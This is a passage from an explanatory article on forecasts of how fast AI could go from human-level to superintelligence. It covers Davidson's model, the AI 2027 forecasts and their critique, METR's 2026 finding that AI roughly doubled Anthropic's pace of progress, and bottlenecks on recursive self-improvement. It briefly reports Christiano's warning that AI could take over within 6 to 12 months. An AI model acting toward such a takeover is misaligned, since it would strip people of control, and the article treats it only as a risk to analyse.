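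Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay in an online chat. Yudkowsky agreed that weaker systems would come first, but not that they would have nearly as much effect. He pointed out that a nuclear reactor that almost sustained a chain reaction existed only an hour before the first one that did, and that chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also thought regulation would stop weaker AI from affecting GDP much, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when approval takes most of the time. He therefore expected growth to look normal until an AI could get around such obstacles.

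Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build spaceships, but AI developers are trying to make AI useful, so its usefulness should improve more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution still showed that a small change in design could produce a huge gain in general ability. Both arguments relied on analogy, and the AI of 2021 was too weak to test them.

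Yudkowsky's and Christiano's positions were also closer than the labels suggest. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. They mostly disagreed about the world before superintelligence, and Christiano's test doesn't measure how long the step from AGI to superintelligence would take.

### Davidson's continuous but fast takeoff

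Seven weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, Davidson argued in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* that AI could improve continuously and still take off within a few years. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where no point is much lower than the point a millimetre away but the slope is still terrifying.

Davidson guessed that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. He expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year between those points, and possibly a hundredfold. At five times a year, crossing the gap would take almost six years:

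$$\frac{\log 10{,}000}{\log 5} \approx 5.7$$

With hundredfold growth a year, takeoff would take two years. Davidson's best guess of three years implies growth of about 22-fold a year, which is only about a third faster, on a logarithmic scale, than the tenfold growth that Google DeepMind researchers later estimated for recent years. On his assumptions, takeoff could be fast without a sudden jump or a very large acceleration.

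He expected the step from AGI to superintelligence to take less than a year because companies could then put a huge amount of AI labour to work on AI research. He expected the economy to change more slowly. If AI did what people wanted, he thought companies would take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of economic tasks to using it for more than 95%.

Yudkowsky had already given self-improvement as one reason to expect a sudden takeoff, but Davidson modelled it as gradual automation, with weaker AI speeding up the work on its successors. Someone could now accept Christiano's view that progress would be continuous and still expect superintelligence within months of AGI.

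Davidson's model also shows why an earlier AGI date doesn't determine how fast takeoff will be. If AGI is easier to build than people thought, it arrives sooner and takeoff is usually faster. But if the difficulty of AGI stays the same, a takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by about three years, because AI that can help substantially with research arrives later and people have to do more of the work without it.

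### Aschenbrenner and the reasoning models

Davidson thought AGI was unlikely by 2030, and his model gave 2040. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected it much sooner. In an abstract for a talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He estimated that more computing power and better algorithms were together increasing effective compute about tenfold a year, and he expected further gains from turning chatbots into agents. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student, and he expected another jump of that size by 2027.

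In his essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that after AGI arrived, AI would automate AI research and make a decade of progress in about a year. His AGI date was 13 years earlier than the date from Davidson's model, but his takeoff was about as fast. Because the two forecasts came from different people, they don't show that anyone changed their mind. Aschenbrenner also invests in AI (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024), so he had a financial reason to want others to share his optimism.

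OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, led more people to expect AI to transform the world soon. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026), short timelines became widespread in the AI world in early 2025, but in the second half of the year people's forecasts became longer than they had been before reasoning models. Wiblin was discussing when AI would transform the world, not how long takeoff would last.

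Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that AI can complete, helps explain the excitement. Lifland and Jurkovic noted in *Timelines Forecast* (2025) that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every three and a half months since the start of 2024. If the faster trend continued, AI would automate coding years earlier than under the slower one.

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, doubted that the faster progress would continue. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he suggested that progress had sped up because companies were rapidly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. They couldn't keep increasing it that quickly once it took up most of the computing power they used for training. He thought it plausible, but not likely, that time horizons had instead begun the steep rise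 he expected a year or two before AI could complete tasks of any length.

### The takeoff in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with separate forecasts of timelines and takeoff. The timeline forecast covers the period until the first "superhuman coder", an AI that matches a leading company's best engineer at all the coding for AI research, but works much faster and more cheaply. The takeoff forecast covers the period from then to superintelligence.

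*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimated how long each step would take if people did all the research with a fixed supply of computing power. It then estimated how much AI would speed up the work at the beginning and end of each step, and simulated the result. All the figures are medians or best guesses.

| Step | Time with human researchers only | Speed-up from AI | Forecast dates |
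|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no delay | 5 to 25 times | March to July 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than any human | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | July to November 2027 |
| Vastly better AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | November 2027 to April 2028 |

The human-only times add up to 118 years, which AI would shorten to 13 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research only five times faster, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results.

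The forecast of about one year was extremely uncertain. The 80% range for the time humans alone would need to complete the last step was 2.4 years to a million years, and the 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence was June 2027 to after 2100. These dates assumed that the superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027, as it does in the scenario. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later, and Lifland's median for the superhuman coder alone was 2030.

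### What was wrong with the timeline model?

In June 2025, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, attacked the forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. The main target was a curve to which Lifland gave a 45% weight and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic 40%. It started with a time horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling that took 4.5 months. Each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is therefore

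$$4.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots) = \frac{4.5}{1-0.9} = 45$$

months. On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whatever its starting value. One Reddit user changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

titotal accepted that a curve with this property can still be useful for a few years. But the past data couldn't show that this curve was the right one. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two different curves to them almost equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other a time horizon of a few months.

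The model also added a speed-up from AI helping with research. When titotal ran this part backwards, the result implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself had estimated that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland thanked titotal, paid him a $500 reward for finding mistakes and agreed to correct several of them. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They argued that nobody could test every part of a model like theirs against data, and that leaving out important influences would make the forecast worse. According to *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, much of the dispute was about how closely a model's calculations and graphs need to match past data.

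Lifland defended the curve in an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He argued that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so its time horizon must at some point become infinite. He also thought that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks. This is a reasonable argument that doublings will eventually get faster, but it doesn't show when that will start or how much faster they will get. The model's assumptions about both largely determine whether it predicts a superhuman coder in 2027 or many years later.

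The critique covered only timelines, so even a complete victory for titotal would have left the one-year takeoff forecast standing.

### The revision of December 2025

The AI Futures Project replaced both forecasts in December 2025. With Lifland's median settings, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the old model with the disputed curve. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The old model had ignored that new ideas get harder to find. It also had a bug that, according to Lifland and Jurkovic, made the median about nine months too early.

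The other three years came in roughly equal parts from slower growth in computing power and staff, from the computing power that experiments need, and from new estimates of other quantities. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes more of the change to better modelling than to new evidence about AI, which supports titotal's complaint about the old model's structure. But the team didn't abandon faster-than-exponential growth. Lifland told AXRP that he now gave it a weight of about 90%, though often in a much milder form.

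The predicted takeoff also became slower. The new model emphasises research taste, which is skill at choosing and learning from experiments. In the old model, each doubling in how much AI speeds up research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the one before if only research taste were improving.

If the first doubling took three months, ten doublings would take under ten months at the old ratio, but about six and a half years at the new one. The model's simulated takeoffs are faster than the new ratio alone implies, because computing power also grows and coding continues to improve. In 38% of the simulations, research taste alone is enough to make the doublings speed up.

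The new model gave a 38% chance that takeoff from superhuman coder to superintelligence would be at least as fast as the old forecast's median, down from 50%. Part of the reason is that the old forecast assumed a superhuman coder would arrive in early 2027, and in the new model takeoff tends to be faster when the superhuman coder arrives early.

### Did dates or takeoff speeds change more?

The clearest record of changing dates comes from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which lists its forecasters' median years for AGI:

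| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Lifland's median moved 19 years earlier between mid-2022 and April 2025, partly because of GPT-4. Kokotajlo's had reached 2027 before GPT-4 came out, and it stayed there for two years. Both moved their medians later during 2025, even though reasoning models had recently improved quickly. Several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the project's earlier estimate of the most likely year with a later median.

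The takeoff forecasts show no comparable trend:

| Forecast | Starting point | Time to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, January 2023 | AGI | Probably under 1 year |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AI that can automate AI research | About 1 year |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Median of about 1 year |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% chance of under 3 years |
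| Lifland on AXRP, 2026 | Automated coder | Median of 2 years, with a 20% chance of more than about 10 |

The last two forecasts start takeoff at the automated coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff but is less capable than a superhuman coder. This earlier start makes takeoff look longer. Lifland's median was two years for the whole takeoff and 1.25 years from automated coder to AGI, which leaves about nine months from AGI to superintelligence. This figure is rough, because medians don't subtract exactly, and Lifland's AGI is more capable than Davidson's, but it is close to what Davidson expected in 2023. The AI Impacts survey medians for takeoff were also unchanged between 2016 and 2023.

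One reason for the difference is that new AI models give forecasters evidence about timelines every few months, but nobody has observed AI research done without people. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he trusted the new forecasting model's takeoff predictions less than its timelines. He expected little evidence about takeoff in the coming year and thought disagreements about how to model it mattered more.

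## Why did some forecasters expect a faster takeoff by late 2026?

Some forecasters came to expect a faster takeoff because METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI itself was probably the main reason. Kokotajlo had expected little evidence about takeoff in 2026, and this was the most direct evidence yet of AI speeding up its own development. Within a week, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI would probably be able to take over AI research in 2027. But Anthropic withheld most of the evidence behind METR's conclusion, and a month earlier Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress.

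### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed employees about fifteen times. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most details about AI systems and their risks had until then come from the companies themselves.

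The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's progress on the index since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Reasoning models arrived during the earlier period, so they can't explain the difference by themselves.

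The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the data in other ways. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast, but it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. A doubling is less than the threefold acceleration over two years that METR asked forecasters about in 2025.

Including recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. These models also made it much harder to argue that Anthropic's Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate hadn't changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could have made that argument.

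METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident the explanation wasn't faster growth in training compute. It also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

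Readers can't check most of this because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other AI developers. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks, and he thinks METR is hinting that the full case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

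### Why is 1.7 times such a large speed-up?

The AI Futures Project tried to isolate the part of the acceleration that came from AI, because that part could feed back into further progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Simple arithmetic gives about the same answer. If the index is rising 1.9 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI is

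$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

The same calculation gives about 1.2 if overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, and 2.6 if it is three times as fast.

The figure was unexpectedly high. Less than three months earlier, the project's most aggressive forecast, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large in November 2026. Actual AI progress also seemed to be five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

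A company whose staff become 1.7 times as productive would speed up by much less than this. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Researchers mainly affect algorithms, which are only one source of AI progress. Suppose that algorithms and training compute each normally supply half of the growth in effective compute, and that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, algorithms have to improve 2.4 times as fast:

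$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2.4 = 1.7$$

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the simple model that Cotra uses, research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of each. Without extra computing power for experiments, improving algorithms 2.4 times as fast therefore takes

$$2.4^2 \approx 5.8$$

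times as much research labour. On the same assumptions, making staff 1.7 times as productive would speed up algorithms by about 30% and overall progress by only 15%.

Cotra starts from METR's twofold figure and allows for uncertainty about AI's share of it, which gives a four- to ninefold increase in labour. She then raises her estimate to about tenfold because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She compares the result to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is better than having ten times as many researchers, who would have to coordinate and would often wait for one another.

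Earlier estimates were much lower than tenfold. Before Anthropic announced Mythos, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI had made research engineering about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were producing eight times as much code. Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that the new code was as good as the old, but others at METR disagreed. Anthropic said that the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

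Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised another Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Still, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, said earlier in 2026 that a real fourfold gain would radically shorten his timelines.

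### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

Lifland and colleagues focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that a company would choose to use on its own over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a SAR would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. METR's assessment was the biggest single reason for the change.

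They compared several ways of estimating the date:

| Method | When a SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much Anthropic's staff say AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's R&D is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
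| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of an explosion driven by software | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only those simulations from the full AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research taste method gives two dates because one calculation allows for uncertainty in the model's inputs and the other doesn't. For the capability index, the December date assumes the staff's estimates are accurate. The July date assumes AI was barely automating research a year earlier, so all the speed-up has happened since then.

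The dates found by extending the trends in research taste, staff estimates or automation could be too late, because they leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research. But the dates based on staff estimates could be too early if staff exaggerate how much AI helps them.

The full model gives the earliest date because it includes this further acceleration. In the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up, AI's research taste in September 2026 was also usually better than the simpler method assumes, and typically as good as a median human researcher's. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast moved later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in the simulations that met both conditions than in most of those that matched only the 1.7-fold speed-up.

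Most of the dates fall in 2027, but the methods aren't independent. Several use Anthropic's data from the same year, and more than one uses estimates from its staff. According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd also extended the automation trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. His result confirms the calculation but adds no new data. If Anthropic's progress slows again, most of these forecasts will be too early.

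They also depend on how far one trusts METR. Keeping only the simulations that match its estimate treats that estimate as correct. Someone more cautious might start with the project's earlier 4% chance of such a large speed-up, and think METR was ten times as likely to report one if it was real. Their new probability would be

$$\frac{0.04 \times 10}{0.04 \times 10 + 0.96 \times 1} \approx 0.29$$

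or 29%. That is a big change, but it still leaves the speed-up less likely than not. The project had other evidence too, and it said that it had published quickly and that there might be mistakes in its modelling, though it thought they were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

The takeoff forecast concerns how quickly AI improves after a SAR arrives; the arrival date itself is a timeline forecast. There was a forecast 35–65% chance that before 2028 there would be AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which could automate all white-collar work. Someone who expects a SAR in the second half of 2027 and gives even odds to this more capable AI arriving before 2028 must think the step between them could easily take less than six months.

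### How did other forecasters react?

Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She called the findings the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She also thought further acceleration was a reasonable default expectation, since better AI should speed up researchers even more.

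Paul Christiano's reaction is notable because he is the best-known advocate of a slow takeoff. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Christiano was describing a risk, not necessarily the outcome he thinks most likely. But a takeover in 2027 would come too soon for the slow takeoff he predicted in 2018, in which world output first doubles over four years.

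Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz. That forecast is compatible with the AI Futures Project's dates, but it doesn't show how long Patel thinks takeoff will last.

Mowshowitz put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if companies did nothing to slow down and still had nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thought some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He was cautious partly because small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can greatly change when things happen.

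He changed his forecast only slightly after METR's assessment because he had made most of the change before it. Anthropic had been saying for months that AI was accelerating its research, and six weeks earlier it had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Mowshowitz asked why anyone needed METR to confirm this. One good reason is that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, while METR had no stake in the result. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so even people who follow the subject closely had reason to change their forecasts.

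### Anthropic's own threshold

In the first week of November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The statement appeared in the document it had to file with US regulators before selling shares. The threshold comes from the company's July 2026 safety policy. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the acceleration comes from AI doing research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

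Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, so whether Anthropic has crossed it depends on details such as which earlier period to use for comparison. The policy requires overall progress to double but doesn't seem to require AI alone to double it, so a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI wouldn't by itself mean that Anthropic was still below the threshold.

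Anthropic had sounded more certain in August, when its public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

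Anthropic's statement to investors adds little to METR's evidence, because companies have legal reasons to warn investors about anything that might happen, and saying that something "may" happen commits them to very little.

### Is the acceleration real, and is it widespread?

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. One is that the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the company's later progress look faster than it was. The other is that other developers tune their models more to benchmarks, which would raise their scores without making the models equally useful. In that case, the comparison with other developers would be misleading, and Anthropic's own trend would be the better guide.

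Anthropic could also have started tuning its own models more heavily. If so, part of the 1.9-fold rise would reflect better test results without a matching improvement in real work. Outside tests on new tasks would help settle this, but Lorica notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work, such as choosing a promising research direction, may have sped up less.

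Even progress 1.4 times as fast would be a substantial acceleration. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, its contribution alone would make progress about 1.3 times as fast. On the assumptions above, that would require about 2.7 times as much research labour.

Google DeepMind's findings are harder to reconcile with METR's. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

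Both companies may be right about themselves. Anthropic might have better AI for research or use it more effectively. Google DeepMind's staff might be much more productive without any visible effect on the index, since a 1.7-fold gain in productivity would speed up progress by only about 15%. The two companies use different indexes, so one of them may be measuring progress badly. Google DeepMind assessed itself, while METR evaluated Anthropic from outside but relied on data Anthropic supplied. Until someone applies the same method to both companies, METR's result is better evidence about Anthropic than about the whole field.

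Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that Anthropic has sped up but doubts that AI deserves 80% of the credit. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Tadepalli is concerned with the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. If AI lets them produce more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

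$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where *L* is research labour and *C* is computing power for R&D. Suppose both triple relative to their old trends. Software progress then becomes three times as fast, but tripling labour alone would have made it only 1.8 times as fast. In this example, labour alone accounts for about 40% of the increase. Tadepalli's own estimate of AI's share is also below 50%.

Having an incentive to buy that much computing power doesn't mean Anthropic bought it, and AI arguably deserves some credit for making the purchase worthwhile. But the distinction matters for takeoff because Anthropic can copy an AI researcher much more easily than it can obtain more chips. If the acceleration depends on both, a shortage of chips could stop it from compounding as quickly as Cotra's extrapolation assumes.

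Mowshowitz acknowledges that many sceptics remained after METR's assessment. The people who revised their forecasts most publicly had mostly been writing about fast AI progress for years, so they aren't a representative sample of experts. The published takeoff forecasts from the large surveys and expert panels date from before November, so they can't show whether most experts changed their views. Some forecasters also had little reason to change theirs. Moll and Imas, for example, already believed that AI's capabilities were exploding. They doubted that economic growth would follow, and METR didn't measure that.

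## Which assumptions separate forecasts of fast and slow takeoff?

People who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect a slow one disagree mainly about whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. That depends on how quickly researchers run out of easy ideas, how much computing power their experiments need, whether AI can learn to choose good experiments, and how long each new model takes to build. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimated that this feedback loop wasn't yet strong enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself, but plausible changes to the estimate's inputs reverse the result. Forecasters also disagree about how quickly better AI would change the physical world.

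### A small difference that compounds

If the first doubling of AI ability takes a year, five doublings take about 3.4 years when each later doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the one before, and about 7.9 years when each takes 1.23 times as long.

| Doublings | Increase in ability | Years, if each takes 0.81 times as long | Years, if each takes 1.23 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1.0 | 1.0 |
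| 2 | 4 times | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 32 times | 3.4 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 4.6 | 30.1 |

In Ord's equation, these ratios correspond to values of *r* of about 1.3 and 0.7. A thousandfold improvement takes under five years at the higher value and thirty years at the lower, but after two doublings the two paths are only five months apart. Current measurements are too rough to detect that difference. METR's estimates of Anthropic's recent acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method.

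Whether doublings are getting faster also depends on how one measures ability. Ord gives the example of chess programs. Their Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Two forecasters could therefore agree on everything AI will do and still disagree about whether its progress is speeding up, if they measure it differently.

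### Do improvements get easier or harder to find?

Better AI can do more of the research that improves AI, but researchers usually find the easiest improvements first. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort, which is a reason to expect this feedback loop to weaken.

AI software may be an exception. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* found that software was probably improving faster than the number of researchers was growing. If so, doubling research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, which would be enough to make the loop speed up once AI does the research.

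Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep getting faster even if a company added no people, chips or data. In their model, this happens when

$$a \times b \times c > 1$$

Here *a* measures how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, *b* how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and *c* how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. They put *a* at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. They put *c* at 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop then sustains itself if *b* is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

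The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of

$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 0.09$$

or 9% per point. Even this is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and their work is only one part of research effort. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to rise. They point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

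The conclusion also depends heavily on *a*. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, and some cover only pretraining. If progress is tenfold and research effort still triples, *a* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so a gain of 9% would be enough. If progress is 2.5-fold, one estimate for pretraining the largest models, *a* is about 0.8 and the threshold rises to about 18%. The threshold would also be higher if research effort is growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power that internal coding models use had grown 100-fold in six months.

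METR found in November that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. This doesn't establish that the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research can sustain itself, because a company can move from one steady pace to a faster one. For the loop to sustain itself, the pace has to keep rising without more people or chips, and AI companies have been adding both.

An acceleration could also be short-lived. If a program already uses its chips at half their maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed on those chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with designing new kinds of model. Once AI has used up the easy gains, the harder work would limit the rate of progress.

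Companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how much computing power they use to train new models, how they divide their research budgets, and how much each model adds to research output. Ord warns that even good data would cover only the levels of ability AI has reached so far. Whether or not the feedback loop looks explosive today, its strength may change as AI becomes more capable.

### Do experiments need more computing power than researchers can get?

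If a million AI systems doing research have to test every idea on thousands of chips, most of them will be waiting for chips. The shortage matters much less if they can learn as much from smaller or better-chosen experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They used data going back to 2014 on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing power. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can make up for missing computing power, and a takeoff driven only by better software is plausible. If it is below 1, a shortage of computing power eventually holds research back, however many researchers there are.

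Whitfill and Wu's first model gave 2.58. Computing power had become much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee, as one would expect if computing power could replace people. But the leading models had also grown, so an experiment close to full size had become more expensive, even relative to salaries. Counting these large experiments instead of raw computing power changed the estimate to −0.10 on the same data. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

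The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume a constant ratio of research computing to training computing. If the ratio did change, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. AI researchers might therefore invent excellent algorithms that nobody has enough chips to use. But people may have found algorithms that suit large models because companies were building large models. If chips were scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at a fixed size.

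METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) says that the evidence for each proposed bottleneck is not overwhelming and that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. That is a reason to take a fast takeoff seriously, but it doesn't make one likely.

An experiment would provide much better evidence than old spending data. A company could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, but less so if AI agents took the place of some staff. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

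### Can AI learn research taste?

An AI with good research taste would need fewer experiments to learn as much as one with poor taste, so someone who expects AI to acquire good taste should also be less worried that a shortage of chips will slow progress.

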